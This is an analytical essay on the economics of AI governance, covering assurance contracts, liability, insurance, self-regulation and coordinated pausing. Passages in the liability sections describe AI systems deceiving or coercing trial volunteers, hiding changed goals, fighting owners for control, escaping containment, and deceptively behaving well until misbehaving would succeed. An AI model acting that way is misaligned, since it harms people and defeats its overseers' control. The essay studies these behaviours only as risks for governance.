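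These results hold only for large enough groups, and humanity is too small. In the previous section's example, a $1 billion project was worth an average of $12.50 to each of eight billion people, or $100 billion in total. If their values are spread evenly from $0 to $25, Tabarrok's contract would raise √*N*/5 times $25, or about $450,000. Norman's formulas imply that no voluntary contract could raise more than about $515,000 under the same assumptions. Even at that limit, raising $1 billion would take roughly 30 quadrillion people.

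The first condition is also doubtful for AI, because people's fears depend partly on the same evidence. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, shows that the result reverses when private values are correlated. He returns to the polluting plant, whose owner must compensate the neighbours. A mediator can check each neighbour's claim against the others. In the cheapest scheme, neighbours who report serious harm receive money only if everyone else reports it too. With many neighbours, this discourages exaggeration, and the group can reach the efficient decision. But the mediator needs to know exactly how the claims are related, and the neighbours must accept a payment that is usually zero and occasionally enormous. It is hard to imagine a charity raising money from the public this way.

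Another way out would be to find a price that everyone is willing to pay. If all eight billion people valued the project at more than 12.5 cents, a contract that bound them only if all of them signed could fund it. But a single refusal would stop the project, and Huemer's eight people who want the world to end would have no reason to sign.

Asking for only a fraction of the population does not solve the problem either. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers*, model a group that succeeds if enough members take a costly step, such as joining a protest. Members know only their own costs, can wait to see what others do, and cannot recover the cost if the effort fails. If success requires a fixed share of the group, however small, a large enough group fails. For a large group to succeed, the number of people required must grow more slowly than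 *N* to the power of two-thirds, where *N* is the group's size. A group a thousand times larger must therefore need less than a hundred times as many participants. Refunds would not change this, because the result holds even if an ideal mediator hears everyone's costs before anyone acts. But if one volunteer is enough, a larger group does better because it is more likely to include someone willing to act at once. This fits the earlier point that best-shot goods can depend on one highly motivated party.

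The most useful way around this problem is to exclude people who don't pay. Norman finds that a company that can do this can simply charge a fixed fee. In Tabarrok's example, where people value the good at between 0 and 1, a fee of one half would raise about 2,500 units from 10,000 people instead of 20 units. Half of the people would go without the good, although including them would cost nothing. A company can sell secure software or a safety test this way, but it can't exclude anyone from the benefit of avoiding an AI catastrophe.

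### Refund bonuses in the laboratory

People in experiments might be more generous than the theory assumes, or worse at coordinating. *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) tested refund bonuses on groups of ten students at Purdue University. Each student learned privately what a project was worth to them, a random amount between 20 and 100 experimental dollars. If the group pledged 300 within two minutes, each member received their own amount, even if they had pledged nothing. The ten values added up to 600 on average and never to less than 469, so every project was worth funding. But the most that every student would certainly have been willing to contribute was 20, which would have raised only 200.

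Two projects were open at a time. The students could pledge as often as they liked and see the running total. All failed campaigns returned the pledges, and some also paid a 20 per cent bonus, either on all pledges or only on those made in the first minute.

| Treatment | Campaigns funded | Average shortfall when a campaign failed | Average bonus cost per campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund only | 74 of 170 (43.5%) | 86 | 0 |
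| 20% bonus on all pledges | 133 of 220 (60.5%) | 29 | 21 |
| 20% bonus on early pledges | 154 of 230 (67.0%) | 50 | 13 |

Both bonuses did better than refunds alone, and chance is unlikely to explain that, though it could explain the difference between the two bonuses. Without a bonus, campaigns that started slowly tended to fail, and in the failed ones more than two of the ten students gave nothing. With either bonus, fewer than one in ten gave nothing. When the bonus covered all pledges, many students waited, and the typical campaign reached the point where one willing student could complete it only ten seconds before the deadline. When the bonus covered only pledges made in the first minute, the typical campaign reached that point about halfway through.

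Early bonuses could also pay for themselves. If an organiser set a target of 300 for a project that cost 273, it would keep the surplus from successful campaigns and pay the bonuses on failed ones. It would make an average of 16.4 per campaign with early bonuses and 15.4 with no bonus, but only 3.1 with a bonus on all pledges.

This is good evidence that a bonus helps a small group to coordinate. But a third of the campaigns failed even under the best treatment, although every project was worth at least one and a half times its target. Campaigns also succeeded less often as the sessions went on. Five other bonus designs, which Cason and colleagues tested on fewer groups, succeeded between 48 and 63 per cent of the time. No campaign depended on any single pledge, so the students could still hope that others would pay. And with ten people in each, the groups were too small to show much of the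 square-root limit.

The students also knew what each project was worth to them, which donors to AI safety research rarely do. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas argue in *Signaling Quality* (2024) that offering a bonus can signal a project's quality, because an organiser with a bad project is more likely to fall short and have to pay it. In their experiment, organisers offered bonuses more than twice as often for good projects as for bad ones, and investors backed projects with bonuses at more than three times the rate of those without. But investors eventually find out what a project earns. A donor may never learn whether a piece of research made a catastrophe less likely, so a bonus for safety research may be a better sign of popularity than of quality.

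These contracts are still a novelty outside the laboratory. *Update 2 to Dominant Assurance Contract Platform EnsureDone* announced a website for them that opened with three projects.

### Raising money for safety research

Assurance contracts are therefore a poor way to raise a billion dollars from the public, but they could work well among a few large funders. In the first section's example, three laboratories each had $10 million to spend on common protection, and none spent it. Under a contract that binds only if all three sign, each gains $5 million if they all sign and nothing if any refuses, so all three sign. The three $500 billion firms in the last section could share the cost of a $1 billion project in the same way. A donor can also make a gift conditional on contributions from others, as one did for an international nuclear fuel bank.

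Signatories to such a contract consider only their own gains, so the three firms would still turn the project down if it cost $2 billion. Somebody would have to sign on behalf of everyone else, and a government can do that because it can tax the people it signs for. Assurance contracts could help a few governments share a project's cost, but each would still rely on compulsion to raise its share.

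### Binding a handful of laboratories

A contract to slow down needs only a few signatures, which avoids the square-root problem. Each laboratory would promise to keep to a safe pace if all its main rivals made the same promise. Such a contract suits restraint particularly well if restraint is a weakest-link good, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. No laboratory can then free ride on the others' caution, so the main obstacle is the fear of holding back for nothing, which an assurance contract removes.

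Such a contract could help even without a court to enforce it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms facing intermediate levels of risk may settle on either racing or restraint. A conditional promise could move them to restraint, and the fear of restarting the race might then keep them there. Developers' conditional offers to pause are an informal version of such a promise.

If that fear is not enough, the contract needs enforcement, and restraint is much harder to enforce than payment. A signatory in Tabarrok's model owes a single sum of money, and anyone can see whether the town has a dike. A laboratory that signs a pause has to keep its promise every day, mostly inside its own data centres. The contract makes it pointless to refuse in the hope that the others will pause anyway, but it doesn't stop a laboratory from signing and then training a model in secret.

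Suppose secret training would be worth $100 billion to a laboratory that got away with it. To discourage cheating, each laboratory pays a deposit that it loses if inspectors catch it. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the deposit must be at least $100 billion. If they catch nine in ten, about $11 billion is enough, but if they catch only one in ten, it must be $900 billion, which is more than a $500 billion firm could pay. Having few signatories makes inspection cheaper but does not reduce the gain from cheating. That gain may even grow as more rivals join the pause, because a cheat would then have fewer active competitors.

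A refund bonus is of limited use here. It could pay laboratories for signing a pact that then failed, which would help if each was only waiting for the others to sign. But a laboratory that expects to win the race may prefer racing to a general pause, and a small bonus will not change that. Paying it enough to join would be difficult, because only the laboratory knows how much that is and it has an incentive to exaggerate.

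Segal's *Contracting with Externalities* shows that an organiser who can make each offer depend on everyone's replies can reach an efficient outcome by threatening holdouts with the harshest available punishment. The method fails when there are many parties and some uncertainty about their replies, because no single reply then decides the outcome. It therefore suits a small group of laboratories better than the public. But the harshest punishment the other laboratories can impose on a holdout may be to race at full speed, which would endanger them too.

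The companies that would need to sign are also harder to identify than the residents of Tabarrok's town. A pause among today's leaders gives other companies time to catch up, and a contract cannot bind a company that has not signed it. Within one country, a minimal state could enforce the pact if competition law allowed it. Laboratories in rival countries have no common court, so their governments would probably have to agree first. Battaglini and Palfrey note that countries took an average of 810 days to ratify the United Nations climate convention of 1992, which is longer than the 18 months the race lasts in the main scenario of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

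## The case for liability and insurance

Liability could make developers count the losses that a contract among themselves leaves out, because they would have to pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of damage this year. Its developer would expect to pay $10 million on average, and a safety test that halves the chance would save it $5 million on average. The developer will run the test if it costs $2 million and skip it if it costs $6 million, and both choices are also the best ones for society. No official has to choose the tests, which helps because the developer usually knows its own models better.

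Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, made this case in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He was replying to three scholars who saw tort law, which lets victims sue for compensation, as a stopgap until regulators take over. For most accidents, courts apply a negligence rule, so a defendant pays only if it was careless. Under strict liability, the defendant pays however careful it was, so judges don't have to decide how much testing is enough. Courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, and in *Your AI Breaks It?* Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger.

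### Damages that a firm cannot pay

The argument fails when the damages exceed what the developer can lose. Suppose a developer's model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage this year, but the developer can lose only $100 billion before it goes bankrupt. A $2 billion precaution would halve the chance of that damage.

| | Firm that could pay in full | Firm that can lose only $100 billion |
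|---|---|---|
| Damages it expects to pay | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| What it saves by halving the risk | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Does it buy the precaution? | Yes | No |

The smaller firm is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the damages a court could order, so it acts as if the disaster were a tenth of its real size. A shutdown system that cut the damage from $1 trillion to $200 billion would save the public $800 billion, but the firm would gain nothing from it because it would go bankrupt either way.

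Cristian Trout examines this problem in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, though it did not fund the research. He cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of the effect. He also mentions an opposing effect. A firm cannot lose in bankruptcy what it has already spent on prevention, so prevention costs it slightly less than the full price. This difference hardly matters for rare disasters, and in the example it takes about $10 million off a price of $2 billion.

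Insurance could restore the missing incentive. An insurer that had to pay the whole $1 trillion would charge at least $10 billion a year, or $5 billion if the firm took the precaution. The firm would then spend $2 billion on the precaution to save $5 billion in premiums. But it would not buy this policy voluntarily, because it would pay $10 billion to avoid an expected loss of $1 billion. The law would have to make the firm liable and require it to buy the insurance. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance will probably not work without liability.

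No private insurer could pay $1 trillion, however, so several authors have looked for other ways to charge developers for a catastrophe.

### Making rivals pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers should cover the rest. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from figures such as computing power and AI revenue. Friedman takes the idea from the American funds through which insurers pay the customers of a failed competitor.

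Suppose the firm in the example has four rivals, each with $100 billion to lose. The victims now receive $500 billion instead of $100 billion. The responsible firm still has $100 billion at stake, but now each of its rivals does too. Halving the risk saves each of the five firms $0.5 billion, or $2.5 billion in total, so they would gain by sharing the $2 billion cost of the precaution. An assurance contract could help them agree to do it. They would still turn down a $3 billion precaution, although it would be worth $5 billion to society.

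Friedman expects the firms to monitor one another, share safety tools and perhaps insure each other. Sharing liability could also make a firm less careful. He argues that the simplest remedy is to charge the rivals only after the responsible firm has run out of money. He hesitates over this rule because a bankrupt developer's staff and technology might pass to a less careful one. The scheme also relies on rivals being able to influence each other, since a careful firm that cannot inspect or stop a reckless competitor cannot prevent the harm it would have to help pay for.

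### Making developers pay for near misses

Weil would charge the developer much earlier. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, struggles to find volunteers, and deceives or coerces people into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. The system was plainly not doing what its developer wanted, and the developer could not have known that the harm would be so limited. Weil would therefore have the jury add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked. If the system had a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction, the developer would pay a millionth of the value of everything extinction would destroy.

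His formula for one plaintiff's share of that sum is

*S* = *N* × (*CP*/*CT*) × (*EP*/*EA*).

*N* is the expected harm that no court could compensate. *CP*/*CT* is the plaintiff's share of the harm that courts can compensate. *EP*/*EA* measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected to the larger risk, compared with the average injury.

Suppose a jury values a life at $10 million and counts only the eight billion people alive today. Extinction then costs $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of it costs $80 billion. If the trial did $100 million of harm in total, a patient who suffered $1 million of that harm gets 1 per cent of the $80 billion, or $800 million. If precautions against that patient's injury reduce the risk of extinction only a fifth as much as precautions against the average injury, the award falls to $160 million.

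A developer that halves the number of injured patients without making extinction less likely still owes $80 billion, as Weil intends. But a developer that prevents every visible accident owes nothing, even if its system remains just as likely to kill everyone. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he concedes that liability could lead companies to eliminate warning shots without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. In response, he proposes giving heavy weight to the connection between the injury and the larger risk, but this adjusts the damages only when somebody has been hurt.

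The judgment-proof problem also recurs. A firm with $100 billion can pay damages of $80 billion, but not the $800 billion it would owe if the chance of extinction was one in 100,000. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that such awards might be unconstitutional in the United States, that juries' estimates would vary wildly, and that developers might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in preventing harm.

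The economist Robin Hanson would give juries less to estimate. His proposal in *Foom Liability* concerns an AI that rapidly improves itself, hides the fact that its goals have changed, and escapes its owners' control. He doubts that this will happen soon, and wants a rule that helps a lot if the danger is real and costs little if it is not. Owners would be strictly liable, would have to carry insurance, and would pay damages of

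*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*.

*H* is the harm to the victims, and lawmakers choose *M* and *F*. *N* is the number of these eight conditions that contributed to the harm:

- The AI was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owners monitored it negligently.
- Its values had changed greatly.
- It fought its owners for control of itself.
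- It stole property from someone other than its owners.

With *M* at $10 million and *F* at 2, an accident that did $1 million of harm would cost the owner $11 million if none of the conditions contributed, $176 million if four did, and $2.8 billion if all eight did. If *F* were 3, the last figure would be $72 billion. The jury doesn't have to estimate the chance of extinction, but only because lawmakers in effect do so when they choose *F*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more pessimistic about AI than Hanson, commented that he could see the rule helping if it were enforced worldwide.

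### Making developers pay for the risk itself

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, proposes "apocalypse insurance", under which a developer would pay everyone whose life it endangers, before any accident, for permission to take the risk. Airlines could in theory make the same bargain with the people below their flight paths. The payment would rise with the danger, so a reckless developer could not afford to operate. Soares bases the proposal on property rights, arguing that taking risks with other people's lives without being able to pay for them is a kind of theft.

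The price could be enormous, and it depends heavily on how one values a life. One critic started with an estimate by forecasters with good track records, who gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing an apocalypse before 2100. He valued the world at 20 years of its economic output and spread the payments over 77 years, which came to about $100 billion a year. That figure leaves out the value of the lives themselves. If each person wanted $10 to accept a one-in-a-million chance of death, the same risk would cost about $500 per person each year, or $4 trillion in total.

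Some people would refuse any price. If each person has a veto, the scheme amounts to a ban on frontier AI. Otherwise, someone must set a price on behalf of those who refuse. The critic also objected that a developer could offer humanity a slightly larger share of the wealth its AI might create, and carry on as before. Soares had allowed for some payment of this kind, but did not claim to have a complete plan.

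### What insurers could add

Most of these schemes treat insurance mainly as a source of money. Trout asks whether insurers could also make developers more careful. His framework starts from an ideal firm that is fully informed and bears all the harm it causes. This firm takes care up to the point where one more unit of care would cost more than the harm it prevents, a level we can call 100.

Trout then subtracts the effect of *background distortions*, the reasons real firms take less care than an ideal firm would. Suppose these lower the level of care to 40. Insurance lowers it further, say to 30, through *moral hazard*, the drop in care that follows when somebody else bears the loss. The insurer's own efforts at *loss prevention* then raise it again. If they raise it to 55, care is 15 higher than it would be without insurance, which Trout calls a *net regulatory effect*. If they raise it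 only to 35, people would have been safer without insurance. An ideal firm has no shortfall for the insurer to correct, so insurance can improve safety only where incentives are already poor.

Trout finds many distortions in frontier AI besides the race for market share and the spillovers from safety research. All developers would suffer from the public reaction to one company's accident, but each would rather leave prevention to the others. The developer most willing to race ahead is also likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. Insurers are not in that race and are used to thinking about rare disasters.

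Trout was surprised to conclude that judgment-proofness was not the most important of these distortions. He asked whether developers could pay $20 billion, which he takes to be roughly the most that private insurers would cover. Large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft clearly could, but many start-ups could not. This finding is about disasters of that size, and even a company with several hundred billion dollars of assets is judgment-proof for the $1 trillion disaster above.

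An insurer can charge careful firms less, inspect them, make cover conditional on safeguards, and require policyholders to bear part of every loss. It can also pay for research. A homeowner who fireproofs one house also protects the neighbours but captures none of that benefit, whereas an insurer covering the whole street gains from the protection of every house. A single insurer for all frontier developers would likewise keep much of the benefit of safety work that now spills over to competitors. Even if it could not tell careful developers from careless ones, it could charge more for larger operations, which would discourage reckless growth.

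But insurers want to reduce their payouts, and hiring lawyers is sometimes a cheaper way to do that than improving safety. After some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by insurers have kept investigators' findings from the victims to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Under a negligence rule, an insurer with a monopoly may even prefer low safety standards, because courts judge a firm against its industry's usual practice. Trout therefore favours strict liability, which leaves less to dispute because it doesn't require proof of negligence.

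He also thinks that the effect of compulsory insurance depends on how lawmakers design it, and contrasts two versions:

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and the businesses that use their models | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | A wide variety, many of them small and frequent | Specific catastrophic risks |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
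| Exclusions | Many | None for harms such as infrastructure failure or biological weapons |
| Who may provide the cover | Almost any insurer, including a firm's own subsidiary | Only financially strong insurers, and no subsidiaries that insure just their parent |

Trout expects the broad mandate to achieve little. Insurers would compete for customers and learn the right price from claims as they came in, while the largest companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries. Under the narrow mandate, a single claim might cost an insurer billions, so it would have to study the danger in advance.

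Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to provide such cover, so Trout wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual. A mutual returns its surplus to its members, can borrow their engineers, and can use peer pressure. If developers did not set one up, governments could force insurers to provide the cover jointly, at higher premiums.

The companies that own a mutual would be the same ones that are racing each other. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that no single member would control the board. However, all the members might want lenient rules. Even the deep mandate's $2 billion would cover only 0.2 per cent of a $1 trillion loss. Trout's case for insurance as protection against an AI catastrophe therefore rests on the same assumption as Weil's, that precautions against smaller disasters also work against the largest ones.

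### When nobody is left to claim

If a disaster kills everyone, nobody is left to sue, award damages or pay them. An insurer could charge almost nothing for extinction cover because it would never have to pay a claim. A developer's managers would die too, so they have a reason to be careful with or without liability.

Charging for near misses avoids this problem only if dangerous systems usually cause smaller accidents first. Hanson expects them to, because his extreme scenario requires many things to go wrong together. For every AI that destroys humanity, he expects many that try to hide their plans and fail, or that escape but cannot do much damage. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, points to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He argues that the gravest scenarios would also involve the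 weakened safeguards and failed containment behind this incident.

The incident is good evidence that there will be some warnings, but not that every catastrophe will come after one. An AI that is good at deception might behave well until misbehaving would succeed. Weil, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, accepts that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. Near-miss damages are therefore most useful against clumsy systems, which may not include the most dangerous ones.

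Developers can be charged in advance for the risk of a catastrophe, even one that would come without warning and leave no survivors. Trout (2024) proposes that they pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on its risk. But nothing would correct a fee that was set wrong. An insurer that charges too little for car accidents loses money and raises its prices, but one that charged too little for the risk of extinction would make a profit every year until extinction happened.

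Trout would therefore set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers. The survey would reward answers that are more common than the respondents predicted, which encourages each respondent to be honest if most of the others are. Developers would have a reason to understate the danger, so the government could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

Honest experts would still disagree. Friedman cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of an extinction-level event at 5 per cent, and notes that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts it above 50 per cent. A fee based on Hinton's estimate would be more than a hundred times as high as one based on the forecasters' 0.38 per cent, though these figures may not all cover the same period. Surveying experts can identify the median estimate, but not whether it is accurate.

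A rough fee could still be better than none, since developers currently pay nothing for this risk. The fee would also raise money, and Trout proposes spending some of it on safety research by matching developers' own contributions in a way that favours projects with many backers. Under the usual formula, a project that received $1 million from each of three laboratories would end up with $9 million in total, while one that received $3 million from a single laboratory would get no extra money.

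### How much state the proposals need

| Proposal | Who pays, and when | Who enforces it | Sense of "without the state" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weil's punitive damages | The developer, after a near miss | Judges and juries | Minimal state |
| Hanson's formula | The AI's owner or its insurer, after an accident | Courts, and officials who check that owners are insured | State-backed supply |
| Friedman's shared liability | The responsible firm and then its rivals, after a catastrophe | Courts, under a new statute | State-backed supply |
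| Trout's narrow, deep mandate | Frontier developers, through regular premiums | The state requires cover, and the insurer enforces safety rules | State-backed supply |
| Trout's fee | The developer, before each large training run | A government agency | None, since the fee is a tax on risk |
| Soares's apocalypse insurance | The developer, before it takes the risk | Trading partners who refuse to deal with firms that do not pay | No state |

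Only Soares's proposed boycott could in principle work without a state, and he doubts that the world can organise it. In practice he wants governments to enforce a worldwide halt to AI development. Weil's proposal for punitive damages comes closest to needing only a minimal state, because courts could adopt it without new legislation. But if the damages exceed what a developer owns, someone must also compel it to buy insurance.

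Weil now supports compulsory insurance, and argues that a government could oversee it without knowing much about AI. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers can pay, while the insurers would assess the developers. That is plausible for losses that insurers can bear. For extreme losses, he thinks insurers, like developers, couldn't pay in full, so he would make them publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of risks that premiums don't reflect. The government would therefore still need its own experts for the risks that matter most here. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, likewise expect that covering a loss of control over AI may require a developers' mutual, government backstops and special liability laws.

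Even plain strict liability may need a statute. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model bill for American states. The bill declares frontier AI development abnormally dangerous, makes developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, and bars the defence that the model acted on its own.

Of these rules, only a tax or a ban would cover some harms. When one laboratory releases a more powerful model, its rivals may speed up and take less care, but Weil thinks it neither feasible nor appropriate to hold the first laboratory liable for what they do. Liability can therefore make developers pay for their own accidents, but not for the harm they cause by intensifying the race. Unless other countries enforce the judgment, courts, insurers and victims may also be unable to hold a developer abroad to account.

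## The case for letting the industry regulate itself

Lawsuits come only after an accident, and they cannot address the harm a developer does by pressuring its rivals to hurry. Developers could restrain the race directly by agreeing on safety rules and enforcing them on each other, as American nuclear operators and chemical manufacturers have tried to do.

### Why developers might do it better

Only a few companies build frontier models, and Olson expected small groups to find it easier to act together. These companies also know the most about their own models. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that private bodies would adopt new technology, including the AI tools that good testing will need, faster than a government agency would. He also doubts that legislatures would pay for the work. The American agency that enforces export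 controls on AI chips had support from both parties, but it was short of money and relied on outdated computer systems. He concedes that the British and American governments hired able experts for their AI safety institutes.

Speed matters because developers update their models almost weekly. Lawmakers have defined frontier models by thresholds such as the computing power used in training. Ball points out that many of these thresholds would not have covered the first reasoning models, even though they were plainly at the frontier. A private body could correct such a definition without waiting for a legislature.

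Governments are sometimes fast, though. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes how Chinese officials quickly turned broad rules for generative AI into specific tests. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a sample of acceptable ones. Such a test is much harder to write for a danger nobody has seen yet, and private experts would have the same difficulty.

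Defenders also argue that a disaster caused by one developer would hurt every developer, by frightening customers and provoking harsh laws. But as Trout pointed out, each developer would still rather leave prevention to the others. An agreement therefore needs something to stop companies from breaking it. The simplest candidate is the prospect of dealing with the same rivals again.

### When companies will keep an agreement

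Suppose each developer earns *c* in every period in which they all follow the rules. A developer that cheats earns *d* once. The others then abandon the rules too, and everyone earns *p* from then on. Each developer values a dollar next period at δ dollars today, where δ is between 0 and 1, so δ is the weight it puts on the future. Following the rules is worth *c*/(1 − δ) in total, and cheating is worth *d* + δ*p*/(1 − δ). A developer does at least as well by following the rules if

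δ ≥ (*d* − *c*)/(*d* − *p*).

With *c* = 10, *d* = 30 and *p* = 4, the weight must be at least 20/26, or about 0.77. At a weight of 0.8, following the rules is worth 50 and cheating is worth 46, but at 0.7, following them is worth 33 and cheating is worth 39.

The weight also depends on the chance of there being a next period. A developer that discounts next year's earnings by 5 per cent, and sees a 20 per cent chance that the race will be over by then, has a weight of 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, which is slightly too low. Askell and colleagues note that very fast progress would make AI development more like a game played once. They also think that sudden leaps would make lawsuits less useful than self-regulation, which can act before any harm occurs. Rapid progress may therefore make self-regulation hardest to sustain when it is most needed.

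The calculation assumes that the others notice cheating after one period and can still punish it. If they take longer, the cheat earns 30 several times before its earnings fall to 4. If it has already won the race, they cannot punish it at all. Suppose the winner goes on earning 30 in every period. These are the weights that would then keep developers honest:

| What happens after a developer cheats | Weight on the future needed |
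|---|---|
| The others respond after one period | 0.77 |
| They respond after two periods | 0.88 |
| They respond after four periods | 0.94 |
| They never find out | No weight is enough |
| They respond after one period, but there is a 10% chance that the cheat has already won | 0.85 |
| The same, with a chance of 24% or more | No weight is enough |

In the last row, a cheat can expect to earn more than 10 per period even after the others respond, so caring about the future no longer discourages cheating. Fear of a catastrophe does discourage it, because it lowers what a cheat can expect to earn, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But every developer has to meet the condition, including one that is about to run out of money and cares mainly about this year. Even an agreement that all of them keep will be only as strict as suits them.

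### Making cheating less attractive

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make a developer more likely to cooperate:

- It trusts its rivals to cooperate.
- It gains a lot if everyone cooperates.
- It loses little if it cooperates and a rival does not.
- It gains little by cheating on a rival that cooperates.
- It loses a lot if everyone cheats.

Trust does not make developers careful if they can gain too much by cheating. Suppose two developers meet only once. Each gets 10 if both are careful and 4 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the careful one gets 0. If a lone cheat gets 30, a developer will cheat however much it trusts the other. If customers punish carelessness so that a lone cheat gets only 8, a developer will be careful when it thinks its rival is more than 67 per cent likely to be careful too. If a donor also raises the payoff of a lone careful developer from 0 to 2,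 that threshold falls to 50 per cent.

Askell and colleagues suggest joint safety research, rewards such as early access to new computer chips, and opening laboratories to outside scrutiny. Companies could open up gradually, so that none gains much by cheating at any one step. Askell and colleagues also warn that companies may be unable to tell whether a rival has broken a vague agreement. Lawsuits and regulation also make cheating less profitable, but a minimal state could provide only for lawsuits.

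### Pausing when a model fails a test

A clear trigger for pausing would make cheating easier to recognise. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops work on similar models and publishes no related research. The other developers receive a warning and pause their own similar work. The developer whose model failed isolates it, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes when the models meet a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

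If all developers pause when one reports a failure, that developer does not lose its lead, so it has less reason to hide the result. Each developer also has a reason to share safety methods, because a rival's failure would interrupt its own work. But a company that has fallen behind might welcome a pause as a chance to catch up, and a leader might trigger one to hold back its competitors.

The proposal comes in four main versions:

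| Version | Who enforces the pause | What it needs from the state | Sense of "without the state" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, though the public and whistleblowers can apply pressure | Nothing specific to safety | No state |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers, through contractual penalties | Courts, and perhaps an antitrust exemption | Minimal state, or state-backed supply if it needs the exemption |
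| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests every developer's models under contract | Courts, and competition law that permits the arrangement | Minimal state |
| Legal requirement | A regulator that can investigate and impose fines | A law and a public authority | State-backed supply |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could make pausing a condition of membership, so that each company would have a separate contract instead of joining a collective one. Developers could hire different auditors, although the auditors might disagree about what counts as a failure. A regulator might also use powers it already has, such as those for protecting consumers.

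Alaga and Schuett like voluntary pausing least and see it only as a stopgap until something binding replaces it. They consider a mutual auditor the most promising compromise between what would help and what companies might accept, but eventually want a legal requirement. An auditor with access to every company could help the others learn sooner when one cheats, so the agreement could hold even if companies gave less weight to the future. The auditor could also pass on warnings without the companies discussing their plans with each other, which might satisfy competition law.

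Courts often cannot force a company to keep such a contract, only to pay for breaking it, so a developer will keep developing its model if that is worth more to it than the penalty. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue, or having cloud providers cut off computing power during a pause, though a cutoff would not stop a developer that owns its data centres. Developers might also train models to pass the tests without making them safer, which would be harder if the tests were kept secret.

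The proposal's largest gap is that it doesn't specify how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause or which other models count as similar. Companies could agree on the principle and still disagree about every actual case, with billions of dollars at stake.

### Private regulators with a public licence

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, object to leaving such questions to the industry. They think companies lack the authority to decide how much risk the public should bear, even though governments don't have the technical knowledge to write detailed rules. Engineers can settle how to stop a boiler from exploding because everyone wants that, but people disagree about what AI should be allowed to do.

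The proposed solution is a regulatory market. The government sets the results it wants and licenses several private regulators that can show they achieve them. Every AI company must hire one of these regulators, which writes the detailed rules, inspects the company and can collect fines. The regulators compete on cost and convenience, while the licence is meant to stop them from competing on leniency. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of the proposal, distinguishes it from self-regulation because the government chooses the goals.

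To guard against biological weapons, the government would set a deadline for every frontier developer to hire a licensed testing company. An expert panel would license testers whose methods gave high confidence that a model did not help terrorists make listed toxins. The panel would define "high confidence" and revise its standard as it learned more. Because the scheme depends on both a licence and a legal duty, it is state-backed supply.

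Ball's version replaces the duty with a reward. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers that chose to join would be immune from tort suits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Developers would remain liable if a model escaped from their computers and harmed someone.

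Ball defends the immunity by comparing AI to electricity and telephones. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, and he argues that without immunity, a company selling intelligence could face claims over almost anything people do with it. But AI, unlike electricity, can explain how to make a weapon, and its developer can often refuse such a request. The comparison is therefore more convincing for everyday misuse than for catastrophic misuse.

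The immunity is also badly suited to the largest losses. A judgment-proof developer would join mainly to avoid ordinary lawsuits, but after a catastrophe it would also escape paying whatever damages it could afford. Ball allows that lawmakers could limit the immunity to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million of property damage. The developer would then still face the threat of liability for a catastrophe, up to the amount it could pay.

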